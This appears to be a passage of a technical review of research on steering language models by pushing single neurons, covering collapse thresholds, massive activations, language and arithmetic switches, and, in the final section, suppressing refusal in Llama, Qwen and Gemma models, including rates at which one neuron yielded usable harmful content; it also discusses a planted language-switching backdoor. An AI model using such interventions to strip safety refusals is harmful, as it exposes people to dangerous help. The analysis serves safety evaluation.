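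Averages can hide a collapse too. Yang and colleagues summarize side effects as the mean loss across eleven measures, each scaled from 0 to 1. If a push destroyed fluency completely but left the other ten measures unchanged, the mean loss would be at most 1/11, or about 0.09. One of the strongest methods in their comparison has a mean loss of 0.12 at its best overall setting on the larger model, so the push that destroyed fluency would look less harmful by this average.

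## How hard a neuron can be pushed before the output collapses

To find the point of collapse, Liu took 24 random neurons from each of six models, none of them used to develop the theory, and pushed each neuron harder until the text fell below the coherence floor (a distinct-bigram ratio of 0.30). Liu later added two more model families, Mistral and Phi. If the coherence budget B is the right unit for a dose, neurons with very different budgets should collapse at about the same multiple of B.

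### The collapse dose in units of the budget

The table gives each model's average multiple and the write alignment it produces. R² is the share of the variation in collapse dose across a model's neurons that their budgets account for. The participation ratio measures how many dimensions effectively share the stream's length.

| Model | Participation ratio | Collapse dose ÷ B | Write alignment at collapse | R² within the model |
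|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 1.1 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.97 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 5.4 | 1.38 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 7.7 | 1.62 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-4B | 9.1 | 1.37 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 18.7 | 1.65 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.3 | 1.46 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 27.5 | 1.43 | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| Mistral-7B | 184 | 1.79 | 0.87 | 0.74 |

In seven of the eight models, the text collapses at roughly 1.5 times the budget, where the write alignment is 0.83. For the earlier example of a neuron with a budget of 150, the text would collapse at a dose between about 205 and 270. In Gemma-3-4B, a neuron with the same budget would collapse the text at a dose of about 46.

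The seven models differ less in write alignment than in dose, because the curve that links the two is nearly flat at this point. Mistral tolerates a 30% larger dose than Qwen3-4B, but their alignments differ by only 0.06. Individual neurons vary more than the model averages do. In Llama-3.1-8B the standard deviation is 29% of the mean, so neurons one standard deviation below and above the mean collapse at 1.04 and 1.88 times their budgets, which correspond to alignments of 0.72 and 0.88. The budget accounts for only 40% of the variation in that model and 25% in Phi-3.5. Pooling the original six models gives an R² of 0.98, but Liu discards this figure because Gemma's budgets are so much larger than the others that its points alone make the fit look linear.

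The budget therefore gives the right order of magnitude, but Liu has to calibrate the multiple for each model family. A multiple near 1.5 is at least plausible, because at that dose normalization shrinks the stream's original content to 55% of its former size, and the input to later blocks is mostly one vector that is the same at every token and for every prompt. This doesn't explain why Gemma's text collapses at 0.31 times the budget, where the original content keeps 96% of its size.

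### A stream that one dimension dominates

Liu attributes Gemma's fragility to the shape of its residual stream. For a single vector, the usual definition of the participation ratio is

participation ratio = (sum of the squared entries)² / (sum of their fourth powers)

For a vector with four equal entries, (1, 1, 1, 1), the ratio is 16/4 = 4, so all four dimensions count. For (3, 1, 1, 1) it is 144/84, or about 1.7. For (10, 1, 1, 1) it is 10,609/10,003, or about 1.06, because nearly all the length lies in the first entry. Gemma-3-4B's stream has thousands of entries but a median ratio of 1.1. Liu proposes that the computation takes place in the other, smaller dimensions, so a push that is short compared with the whole stream can still overwhelm them.

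The numbers fit this idea better than Liu's paper shows. A ratio of 1.1 means that one dimension holds about 95% of the squared length, so the other dimensions together have a length of about 0.22 times the stream's. A push of 0.31 times the stream's length is then about 1.4 times as long as everything outside the dominant dimension, which is within the range of the other seven models. The match is loose, because rounding in the published ratio alone would allow anything from 1.2 to 2.0. The same arithmetic explains why Phi-3.5 is robust despite its low ratio of 5.4. At that ratio, no dimension can hold more than 43% of the squared length, so the rest of the stream still has at least three quarters of the full length. The effect should appear only when the ratio is very close to 1.

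The evidence for a general trend is weak. Across the eight models, the collapse multiple rises with the participation ratio, but the Spearman rank correlation is 0.67, below the roughly 0.74 needed for significance at the 5% level with eight data points. The correlation drops to 0.50 without Gemma and to 0.20 without both Gemma and Mistral. Liu accepts that the relation is a cliff near 1 rather than a gradual slope, and cites Phi-3.5 as the case that rules out the slope. But only Gemma lies beyond the cliff, and it is also the only model with a second normalization after each block. Its participation ratio, the second normalization or something else about Gemma could be responsible.

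### Massive activations

Researchers study dominant dimensions of this kind under the name "massive activations". *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) counts an entry of the residual stream as massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the median entry. Such entries usually occur in a few fixed dimensions and on a few tokens, especially the first token of the text and punctuation marks.

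How these huge values arise and disappear is fairly well understood. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found that one or two early blocks in Llama and Qwen models write the values, the residual stream carries them through the middle of the network, and one or more blocks near the end cancel them by writing equal values of opposite sign. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also traces the values to one layer in models of different sizes and families.

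In at least one model, massive activations come essentially from a single neuron. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines the early feed-forward block that produces them in Llama-3.2-1B. On the first token, one entry of the block's input was 8.8, while every other entry was below 2 in magnitude. A SwiGLU neuron multiplies two readings of its input, so when one large entry drives both readings, doubling that entry roughly quadruples the activation. One neuron responds to this entry far more strongly than the rest, and the block's output points almost exactly along that neuron's write direction. When Mao and colleagues fed the block random inputs, massive activations appeared if the largest number was in that entry, but not if it was in the other entries they tried. An extreme push along one write direction is therefore part of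 the model's normal operation at the first token.

The model may even depend on it. Owen and colleagues overwrote the massive values at the layer where they first appear, either with zero or with their average over other texts, and measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles:

| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
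| Gemma-3-4B | 6.88 | 172 | 6.90 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

Replacing the values with an average did almost no harm, so they contain hardly any information about the particular text. This supports the assumption that Gemma's computation happens outside the dominant dimension. Setting the values to zero ruined some models and barely affected others, and Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models it would ruin.

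Researchers disagree about whether models need massive activations. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes small models with a separate, protected channel for the answer. Training rebuilt the outlier inside that channel. Sun and colleagues, however, suppressed the outliers by changing the normalization, without making the model worse at predicting text.

Mistral and Llama both have massive activations and tolerate strong pushes, so massive activations alone cannot explain Gemma's fragility. Their position may matter more. In most models they sit on the first token, and the tokens that the model generates have ordinary streams. In Gemma-3-4B, Owen and colleagues also found them on everyday words such as "polished" and "cold", and found that they grew from layer to layer. (*Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) reserves "outlier dimensions" for dimensions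 that are extreme across many inputs, and Gemma's pattern falls somewhere between those and typical massive activations.) Qwen seems to be another family that tolerates strong pushes despite having a few dominant directions in its stream. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that one or two directions hold 50 to 90% of the variance in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the larger Qwen2.5-3B has one of the higher collapse multiples in Liu's table.

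Measuring two models that Liu did not test could separate the possible causes. OLMo 2 normalizes its blocks' outputs, as Gemma does, but Owen and colleagues found no massive activations in it. Falcon-7B has massive activations on ordinary words but does not normalize its blocks' outputs. If Falcon-7B's residual stream also has a participation ratio near 1, Liu's account predicts that Falcon-7B will be fragile and OLMo 2 will not.

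### Super weights: collapse without control

Removing weights can also make a model collapse. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that a tiny fraction of a model's parameters, in some cases just one, are disproportionately important. Apple's summary of that work, *The “Super Weight”*, gives the example of Llama-7B, which completes a sentence sensibly when intact but produces gibberish after one such weight is deleted. Most of these weights are in the down-projection matrices, where each is one entry in a neuron's write direction, and they produce the massive activations.

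A super weight is necessary for nearly everything the model does, but deleting it does not switch the model to a different language or arithmetic operation. Liu treats it as the extreme case of a component that strongly affects the output without selecting a particular behaviour.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the deletions and found that zeroing the published super weights severely damaged all five models they tried. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, but accuracy on a four-choice science test fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, so a multiple-choice score again understated the damage. In five other models, they zeroed the weights of greatest magnitude instead and found no measurable effect. Magnitude alone therefore doesn't identify a super weight, though those five models may still have super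 weights that this selection method missed.

They also found that important weights are not always useful to train. When they trained only the 4,096 largest weights of OLMo-1B, accuracy on the same test fell from 61% to 26%, about the level of guessing. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights in the down-projection matrices raised accuracy to 64%.

Sometimes the output collapses only when several neurons are silenced together. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports a model with four critical neurons. Silencing any three or fewer of them did mild damage, but silencing all four raised perplexity by five to six orders of magnitude.

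Liu's own measurements show that the super weight can't explain much about how strong a push the generated text will survive, although Liu also says that it sets the coherence budget. Liu measures the budget at the positions where the model generates text, and the super weight accounts for only 3 to 12% of the stream's length at those positions. It accounts for 95 to 99% at the first token, which may well explain why a push hardly turns that token's stream.

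### A window closed by a low ceiling

Suppose again that the budget is 150, and that a behaviour flips at a write alignment of 0.30, about where Liu's language and arithmetic neurons take effect. That alignment requires a dose of 47. A stream like Llama's stays coherent up to about 219, so the control window runs from 47 to about 219. A stream like Gemma's collapses near 46, just before the behaviour would flip, so no dose gives coherent control. A behaviour that flips at 0.45, Liu's typical figure for refusal, would need a dose of 76, well past Gemma's collapse.

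This is Liu's explanation for why no coherent dose changed the behaviour of the Gemma refusal neurons. Liu observed the failure, but the explanation relies on a trigger borrowed from Qwen and Llama, because no Gemma neuron reached one. That trigger may not apply to Gemma. If Gemma's text collapses early because its computation occupies only a small part of the stream, a smaller turn might also flip a behaviour. Scaling the trigger of 0.30 down by the same proportion as the collapse dose would put it near 0.07, low enough for some doses to change behaviour without collapsing the text. Testing a language neuron in Gemma by injection would help settle this.

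Liu's ceilings for Gemma are also inconsistent. The random neurons averaged 0.30 and varied little, with a standard deviation of 9% of the mean dose. For two refusal neurons, Liu predicted ceilings of 0.30 and 0.28 but measured 0.22 and 0.09. A third has a ceiling of 0.24 in one of the paper's tables and below 0.1 in its appendix. A ceiling of 0.09 is about eight standard deviations below the average of the random neurons, so these do not seem to be a good guide to the neurons an experimenter would actually want to push. (All these figures come from injection, since a Gemma neuron's own activation can't raise the alignment above 0.19.)

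### Do late layers leave more room?

Liu states that a neuron's budget, meaning how far it can be pushed before the output collapses, grows with depth, and that controllability therefore concentrates in late layers. The first claim is right, because the norm of the residual stream grows with depth. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) reports that the average norm in Llama-3.2-1B rises about a hundredfold from the start of the network to the end.

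The second part does not follow. A larger budget raises the dose needed to flip the behaviour and the dose that causes collapse by the same factor. If the trigger is at half the budget and collapse at one and a half times the budget, the window spans a factor of three whether the budget is 15 or 1,500. Late layers would leave more room only if the ceiling rose in write alignment, and Liu's figures for thirteen Qwen and Llama neurons show the reverse:

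| Relative depth (0 = first layer, 1 = last) | Neurons | Average predicted ceiling | Average measured ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| 0.56 to 0.79 | 8 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| 0.81 to 0.97 | 4 | 0.78 (three neurons) | about 0.50 |

The last average includes the neuron whose ceiling Liu corrected to at least 0.85. The other three neurons in that group had ceilings of 0.46, 0.43 and 0.27. The lowest, in Qwen3-4B, is below Gemma's average of 0.30, so a low ceiling can also occur in a model whose stream is not generally dominated by one dimension. This may not hold if the stream becomes much more concentrated in the last layers, which a single median for the whole model would not show.

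In Qwen2.5-3B, the predicted ceiling falls from 0.93 for the shallowest neuron to 0.78 for the deepest, so the collapse dose drops from 2.5 to 1.25 times the budget. This difference is larger than the one between Mistral and Qwen3-4B, although Liu describes the effect of depth as a secondary correction.

Other kinds of steering have also proved difficult at late layers. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) pushed Gemma-2 models along directions from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks the stream down into more interpretable parts. In the 2-billion-parameter model, coherence collapsed at 92% of the depth. The paper attributes this to the length of the stream, which was about 188 there and 75 two layers earlier, because the strength of the push scaled with that length. But if the push grew in proportion to the stream, it was equally strong at both layers relative to the stream, and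 the later layer tolerated less. In the 9-billion-parameter model, at 86% of the depth, most directions needed a stronger push than any in the test. Pushing at a late layer can therefore both raise the strength needed and lower the strength the model tolerates.

One reason may be that later layers partly undo an early push. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) followed an injected vector through later layers and found that it faded while the stream turned back towards its original direction. An early push passes through many blocks that can weaken it, so the text may stay coherent after a larger initial turn. Late injections in the same experiments had little influence on the output. The paper attributes this partly to the fading, but a late push has fewer layers in which to fade. Its other explanation, that too few layers remain to turn the push into a change of behaviour, is more convincing.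 Liu gives the same reason for two Qwen neurons, at depths of 0.89 and 0.94, that had no effect on behaviour before the text collapsed.

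## Neurons that switch language, arithmetic operation or answer template

In models other than Gemma, Liu found several neurons with wide control windows for harmless behaviours. One switches the language of the answer, two turn addition into multiplication, and four force answers into a fixed template. These behaviours are easier to check than refusal because a program can do most of the scoring by looking for Chinese characters, comparing a number with the correct sum or product, or testing whether every answer has the same wording.

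| Change in behaviour | Model | Layer, neuron | Trigger | Collapse ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English answers become Chinese | Qwen3-4B | 25, 347 | 0.32 | 0.84 |
| Addition becomes multiplication | Llama-3.1-8B | 19, 13312 | 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.84 |
| Addition becomes multiplication | Qwen3.5-2B | 16, 2493 | 0.31 | 0.84 |
| The model calls simple sums impossible | Qwen3.5-2B | 8, 3742 | about 0.6 | above the tested range |

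The three identical ceilings are probably less exact than they look. In the main dose sweep for the Llama neuron, the strongest push reached an alignment of about 0.75, where the output was starting to collapse. In another experiment, a push to 0.90 produced no correct products. The ceiling therefore lies between these values, and the general rule of 1.5 times the budget would put it at about 0.84.

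### The language neuron

The neuron that makes Qwen3-4B answer in Chinese is about 70% of the way through the network. Subtracting its write direction produces Chinese, but adding it does not. The weakest effective push (the trigger) is a relative dose of about 0.34, and the strongest push that keeps the output coherent (the ceiling) is about 1.55, more than four times as large.

Liu tested whether the neuron controls language or only amplifies a hint in the prompt. The prompts were ordinary English questions, English questions about Chinese topics, and English questions with an instruction to answer only in English. Pushing the neuron switched every answer to Chinese in all three conditions, and no answer was in Chinese without the push. Pushing seven random neurons with similar budgets switched no answers.

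None of the ten random neurons from the same layer in the earlier comparison switched the output to Chinese, so pushing a random neuron doesn't usually have that effect. But ten is a small sample. The 95% confidence interval for the share of the layer's neurons that would also switch the language runs from 0 to 28%, so the layer could still contain many others that do.

### Why ablating language neurons changed nothing

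Two months earlier, Liu and colleagues had concluded that language choice in the same model runs mainly through attention. They looked for language neurons by giving each neuron a score:

importance = (d · v) × (change in activation between English and Chinese prompts)

Here d is a language direction, the difference between the average output weights of five common Chinese characters and five common English words. The first factor measures how directly the neuron's write direction favours one language at the final readout. The second measures how strongly the neuron responds to the language of the prompt. The 50 highest-scoring neurons were all in the last four layers, 32 to 35. Ablating them, or even up to 200 neurons, had no effect on language. Liu and colleagues inferred that such neurons respond to a language already selected elsewhere in the model.

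They support this with the feed-forward-to-skip ratio. "Skip" refers to the path by which the residual stream passes a block unchanged. The ratio compares what the last feed-forward block adds along d with what the stream already contains along d when it enters the last layer:

feed-forward-to-skip ratio = |d · last feed-forward output| / |d · stream entering the last layer|

If the incoming stream favours English by 10 points and the last feed-forward block adds 2 more, the ratio is 0.2, and most of the preference was there before the last layer. In Qwen3-4B the ratio is 0.20 for language and 0.57 for refusal, where ablation did have an effect. Liu and colleagues recommend ablation or amplification when the ratio is above 0.3, and injecting d when it is below 0.2. They chose these cut-offs after seeing the results. The ratio's name is also a little misleading, because they found that it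 predicted ablation effects much better when it included what attention carries into the last layer (R² of 0.81, against 0.52 for the feed-forward part alone).

Liu describes the relative dose g as the feed-forward-to-skip ratio for a single neuron. Both divide a feed-forward contribution by the stream, but g uses the full lengths of the two vectors, while the feed-forward-to-skip ratio uses only their components along d. A push at right angles to d can therefore have a relative dose of 1 and add nothing to the feed-forward-to-skip ratio, so a low ratio doesn't rule out changing the language by pushing a single neuron.

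Most of the apparent conflict between the two papers arises because the earlier null result came from ablation, which tests whether a neuron is necessary, while the later switch came from a push, which tests whether it is sufficient. Ablation is also a very small push, since it removes only what the neuron was already contributing. For most neurons, that contribution leaves the write alignment close to zero, far from the 0.3 at which the language flips. Even if the ablated neurons had included the language gate, removing it would probably not have switched an English answer to Chinese.

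The gate was not among the top 50, since it is in layer 25. The two papers therefore tested different neurons and intervened on them differently, and neither reports ablating the gate by itself. Doing so on Chinese prompts would directly test whether the model needs the gate to answer in Chinese. The closest result is for another model, Qwen2.5-3B, where Liu and colleagues ablated up to 200 neurons and found no effect in either direction between English and Chinese.

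### Injecting a language direction

When ablation failed, Liu and colleagues added a multiple of d to the residual stream at the last token during each generation step. This is much closer to Liu's intervention on the language neuron, except that d comes from the output weights and points directly toward Chinese words.

The effect of injection depended on the layer. At a strength of 50, injection in layers 0 to 5 produced garbage, injection in layers 9 to 22 could switch the language, and injection from layer 24 onwards had no effect. Asked for the capital of France, the model wrote "The capital of France是巴黎" (half English, half Chinese) after injection at layer 10. At layer 12 it gave the capital of Belgium, and at layers 18 and 19 it answered correctly in Chinese. The 99.1% success rate on 580 prompts is for injection at layer 20.

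Of 19 models, only Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-0.6B switched in this way. Liu and colleagues propose that injection works only if the model was trained to write both languages, its feed-forward-to-skip ratio is between 0.3 and 1.1, and a single direction can represent the behaviour. The second condition is doubtful because the ratio their table lists for Qwen3-4B, 0.57, is its ratio for refusal. Its ratio for language is 0.20, which would put the paper's best example outside the required range.

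Qwen3.5-2B also doesn't fit the rule, because it meets the conditions on training and ratio but produced degenerate text. *Steering the Language Axis* switched that model from English to Chinese, often with modest pushes. The failure in Qwen3.5-2B may therefore have come from the direction or strength used, and the same could be true of some of the other 15 failures.

Strength may also account for part of the pattern across layers. The residual stream grows with depth, so a fixed strength of 50 is large relative to the stream in early layers and small in late ones. This would explain the garbage output at the start of the network and the lack of effect near the end. Pushing the language neuron at layer 25 switched the language on every prompt, which contradicts Liu and colleagues' description of layers 24 and later as "committed", a term that suggests the choice of language is final by then.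 Repeating the layer sweep with strengths scaled to the size of the stream would show how much the effect still depends on the layer.

### Other studies of language neurons

Independent work has mostly studied large groups of language neurons rather than single ones. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) identified 2,972 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that behave differently for one of seven languages. It used the whole distribution of each neuron's activations, including negative values, while earlier methods counted only how often a neuron's activation was positive.

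The study then replaced the activations of each group with their average over the other languages and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Unusually, replacing the neurons specific to Chinese did almost no harm, because most neurons that react to Chinese also react to other languages, especially Japanese. Replacing 232 neurons that Chinese and Japanese share multiplied perplexity on Chinese text by about 3.5 and on Japanese text by about 2.5.

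A few hundred neurons can thus be necessary for predicting Chinese well, although ablating 200 language neurons in Qwen did not change its output language. These findings are compatible because writing a language well and selecting the output language are different abilities. The models and the methods of selecting neurons also differed. The study found some English neurons that operate at negative activations and can help switch the output to another language. Methods that count only positive activations miss them. The language gate in Qwen3-4B likewise has to be pushed in the negative direction.

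Several studies have steered a model's output language by changing groups of units. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) cites work by Kojima and colleagues that changed the output language by intervening on language-specific neurons. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) added to the activations of such neurons and often got the desired language, but notes that the fluency of the forced text needs more rigorous evaluation. *Neural FOXP2* (2026) edits features from a sparse autoencoder, strengthening those for the target language and weakening those for English. These results make it plausible that feed-forward neurons can steer language, but none replicates the claim that one neuron is enough.

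The best account of how a model switches language internally comes from a study of a deliberately planted backdoor. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) examines Gaperon-8B, whose developers added the backdoor during pre-training. When a prompt ends with a certain three-word Latin phrase, the model continues in French instead of English.

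They traced the effect by copying activations from runs with the phrase into runs where the phrase was corrupted. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 first combine the phrase's tokens at the last position of the prompt, and no single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect. The signal then passes through the middle of the network in a form that language classifiers mostly label as English. The feed-forward block in the last of the 32 layers converts this signal into higher scores for French words, which accounts for about 63% of the effect.

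This supports part of Liu and colleagues' explanation, since attention starts the switch and late feed-forward neurons help express it. It also shows that a signal can change the output language without resembling that language in the middle layers. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the signal is perpendicular to the model's natural French direction, but they found no stable French direction in many of those layers, so the geometry is uncertain. The model may also respond to a planted phrase differently from how it ordinarily chooses a language.

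### Turning addition into multiplication

Llama-3.1-8B normally completes "3+4=" with 7. When Liu intervened on a neuron in layer 19, the model wrote "3 × 4 = 12". The scoring program required the exact product, so garbled text was unlikely to count as a success. The evidence is therefore stronger than for the language switch, where counting Chinese characters can miss collapsed output.

Intervening on the neuron affects only which operation the model applies to the two numbers. The neuron's write direction is the same for every pair of numbers, so the rest of the network must still compute their product.

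The neuron also overrode worked examples of addition in the prompt. The model still multiplied, whereas intervening on random neurons left it adding correctly. When the prompt gave examples of multiplication instead, Liu read all twelve outputs and found that the model was still multiplying. The neuron's effect had looked weaker in the program's scores because the model had started to explain its answers and repeat the examples, which the program couldn't score.

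### Calling simple sums impossible

Liu counted a neuron as a template gate if at least 80% of the model's answers used the same template under intervention. Qwen3.5-2B can add 46 and 84, but a strong enough intervention on one neuron in layer 8 made it reply, "No, I cannot solve this problem because it is mathematically impossible". It gave the same kind of reply to every simple sum in the test. Other template gates made the model open with a passage of logical deduction or rephrase the question.

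The behaviour switches at an alignment of about 0.6, roughly twice the alignment needed to switch language. At that point, normalization shrinks the residual stream's original content to 80% of its former size, compared with 95% when language switches. The text stayed coherent throughout the tested range, so by Liu's measure the intervention can switch the behaviour without collapsing the output.

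The answer-template neuron is weaker evidence of control than the language and arithmetic neurons. Uniform answers show that the push has an effect, but they could also mean that the model is starting to ignore the prompt, which the word-pair ratio would not detect. The reply mentions a mathematical problem, so the model may still be responding to the prompt. Asking the pushed model about history or cooking would test this. If it still called the question mathematically impossible, the neuron would be producing a stock sentence for any input rather than changing how the model handles arithmetic.

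### When the change appears in the text

Liu also measured how many tokens the model had to write before at least half the prompts showed the new behaviour. With the language neuron, the first token was already Chinese at alignments from 0.30 to 0.70.

Weaker pushes took longer to cause the switch. At an alignment of 0.28 it came at the first token, but as the push weakened the delay grew to 3, 8, 24 and then 96 tokens, the last at an alignment of 0.20. Below about 0.18 the switch did not happen. The estimated trigger point therefore depends on how much text the researcher reads. It is near 0.28 if they read only the first token, but reading 96 tokens lowers it to near 0.20, which takes about 30% less dose.

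Liu compares the growing delay to a continuous phase transition in physics, but measured it on only twelve prompts, and the estimates near the boundary are very uncertain. A simpler explanation is that a weak push can tip the choice only at tokens where Chinese is already a close competitor. Longer answers contain more such places, and one Chinese word makes the next more likely. One of Liu's tests supports the second part of this explanation. The effect of the push grew as the model continued its own steered text, but not when Liu made it follow the text of an ordinary, unsteered answer. (Why a threshold exists at all is a separate question.)

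With the multiplication neuron, by contrast, the product did not appear within the first six tokens for any prompt at any of the thirteen doses. At doses in the middle of the window, it appeared at the eighth token, and higher doses did not make it appear sooner. Liu interprets this as a switch that develops over about eight tokens.

Much of the delay may come from the way the model writes its answer. In "3 × 4 = 12", the product appears last, at about the eighth token, as Liu acknowledges in an appendix. The multiplication sign comes well before it, but the program detects only the product, so the neuron may have changed the operation several tokens earlier.

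In another experiment, meant to remove this problem, Liu gave the model the complete sum and the complete product as possible answers and compared their log probabilities. Without a push, the sum led by 3.5. The best push reduced its lead to about 0.4 but never put the product ahead, although the same neuron switched the answer when the model wrote freely. The comparison is imperfect because products tend to be longer than sums, and longer answers usually have lower probabilities. With that caveat, the push seems to account for most of the shift towards the product, and the model's own writing for the rest, since a product is the natural way to continue once the model has written "3 ×".

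### What remains after the push stops

When Liu stopped pushing the multiplication neuron partway through generation, most outputs returned to addition. Depending on the condition, the outputs for one to four of the twelve prompts (8% to 33%) kept multiplying. When Liu stopped pushing the language neuron partway through, 83% to 100% of outputs stayed in Chinese.

This could mean that the push had moved the model into a lasting internal state. To test this, Liu started the model's answer in Chinese without pushing any neuron. The model continued in Chinese on 11 of 12 prompts. When the answer started in the model's usual English, the model never switched to Chinese.

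A paragraph that begins in Chinese usually continues in Chinese, so the text already generated is enough to explain why a language switch persists. A switch that lasts for a whole answer therefore doesn't show that the neuron had to stay active throughout. An arithmetic answer constrains the text after it less, since a new sum can follow a product without seeming odd.

### Behaviours for which searches found no gate

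Liu looked for a neuron that would make Llama-3.1-8B answer in JSON, a structured data format that begins with a bracket or brace. Liu pushed 1,200 neurons from eight layers, one at a time, and none reliably produced JSON. The model wrote valid JSON on all six prompts that asked for it, which showed that the detector for JSON output worked.

A second search found that raising the score of an opening brace was much easier than making the model write valid JSON. The search covered all 57,344 neurons in four layers. It measured how much pushing each neuron raised the brace's score at the first token, then generated text for only the best 24 neurons in each layer. Pushing one neuron made the model produce an opening brace on half the prompts, but no neuron tested this way gave valid JSON on more than one prompt in four.

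These searches could have missed many gates. If none of 1,200 randomly chosen neurons is a gate, up to about 0.25% of all neurons could still be gates at 95% confidence, which is more than 1,100 in a model with about 459,000 neurons. The larger search covered an eighth of the layers and would miss any neuron whose effect appears only after the first token. Liu accepts that later or more distributed control of the format remains possible.

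Liu also tried to make models sort numbers in descending order when the prompt asked for ascending order. In another scan of 1,200 neurons, the highest success rate was two lists out of twelve (17%). Both lists began with their largest number. For example, given 9, 5, 1, 7, 3, a model might write 9, 7, 5, 3, 1 after an intervention on one neuron, and many unrelated neurons had the same effect.

In a follow-up, pushes produced descending order on 17% of trials when the largest number came first, 1% when it came second, and 0% when the list began with its smallest number. Most of the other errors were scrambled lists. The pushes disrupted the sorting, and a few of the disrupted lists happened to come out in descending order. A researcher who didn't read the successful outputs might have reported a weak gate for sort direction.

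Liu and colleagues report similar failures with injected directions. They tried to change how Qwen3-4B approached mathematical problems, whether it reasoned in steps, how it presented code and how it answered factual questions, and found no change at any layer. But they tested strengths only up to 30, where the language direction was just beginning to work. They then tried directions computed from the model's activations, at strengths up to 100, and again found no effect on mathematics. In that experiment they classified each answer by its first token alone, which would also have missed the multiplication neuron's effect.

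## Refusal: what single-neuron interventions change and what they leave in place

Several papers from 2026 report that changing a single neuron is enough to suppress refusal in some open-weight models. How serious this is depends on what the model writes instead. This is harder to judge than the arithmetic test, where a correct product shows that the push worked, because a reply to a harmful request that contains no refusal could be a warning, an evasion, a vague discussion of the topic or the help the user asked for.

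### Replies that neither refuse nor help

Many studies record only whether the model refused. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026), which audits refusal in five models, checks the first 12 tokens of each reply for any of 23 phrases such as "I cannot". This method misses refusals that follow a cooperative opening and doesn't distinguish a stern warning from a set of instructions.

Using a judge instead of a phrase list doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) examines a judge meant to detect successful attacks. The judge reported a successful attack on 61 to 70% of ordinary harmless prompts. On harmful prompts, the attack success rate it reported was almost exactly 100% minus the refusal rate, so it was in effect detecting non-refusals.

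In some cases, most of a model's replies to harmful requests count as neither refusals nor successful attacks. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026), an agent called DrugAgent refused an average of 8.7% of explicitly harmful requests, but only 1.3% of attacks succeeded. If no reply counted as both, 90% were neither. Such replies may be incomplete or technically wrong, for example.

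Refusal rates on harmful requests should also be compared with rates on harmless ones. *RefusalBench* (2026) scored models on biology prompts with Youden's J, which is roughly the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the rate on legitimate ones. Kimi K2.6 refused more often than any other model tested, but its J was close to zero, so it hardly distinguished between the two kinds of request.

*The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) uses three labels instead of two: refusal, safe compliance and unsafe compliance. Liu's three grades suit steering better. At the lowest grade, the reply no longer starts with a refusal phrase, but it may refuse a sentence later or break down. The next grade is a coherent non-refusal, in which the whole reply is readable and never refuses. The highest is usable content, which is also on task and specific enough to give real help beyond what is freely available.

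The grades also differ in how much text a judge has to read. In Liu's tests, replies typically addressed the harmful topic within 32 tokens, but the rate of usable content levelled off only at about 96 to 128 tokens. Requiring the full reply to be coherent can miss usable content, because a reply may provide it and then degenerate. In one of Liu's control tests, a classifier flagged 94% of replies as harmful, but none counted once the full reply had to be coherent. Liu therefore recommends judging content on partial replies and reporting the coherence of the rest separately.

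### Six neurons in Llama

Liu audited six refusal neurons in Llama-3.1-8B on the same 24 requests. Pushing any of them produced coherent non-refusals, at rates from 29 to 96%. Three also produced usable content, on 18, 21 and 21 of the 24 requests. Two never did, and the sixth did so on four requests (17%). Liu does not count the sixth as a genuine success, so the figure of three in six depends partly on the threshold for success. These rates are best cases, since Liu reports each neuron under the conditions where it scored highest on those 24 requests.

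Liu concludes that coherent non-refusal does not predict usable content. The Llama results support a weaker claim, that the rate of coherent non-refusal overstates the rate of usable content. Intervening on one neuron produced coherent non-refusals on 62% of requests and no usable content, a gap too large to be chance. But the neurons with the most non-refusals also seem to have given the most usable content. The neuron with 96% non-refusals gave usable content on 75% of requests, the two with 62% gave it on 17% and 0%, and the one with 29% gave none. The remaining two gave usable content on 88%, and their non-refusal rates should be at least as high, because usable content requires a coherent non-refusal. The two neurons with 62% non-refusals do not differ significantly in usable content, with 24 requests each (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.11).

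The Qwen models provide better evidence for Liu's conclusion. Intervening on the Qwen neurons that Liu audited never produced usable content. One neuron in Qwen2.5-3B gave coherent non-refusals on 20 of 24 requests, while another Qwen neuron changed the opening of almost every reply but gave no coherent non-refusals. In Gemma-3-4B the text collapsed before refusal changed, so the control window was closed.

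### The refusal template in Qwen3-4B

Liu and colleagues had already found that a model can lose its usual refusal phrases and still decline to help. They ablated about 50 neurons in Qwen3-4B and compared its replies to 520 harmful prompts before and after. They report that the format changed on 80% of the prompts and list these changes:

| Before ablation | After ablation | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
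| Refusal | Warning about harm, without help | 296 (57%) |
| Refusal | Unclear | 96 (18%) |
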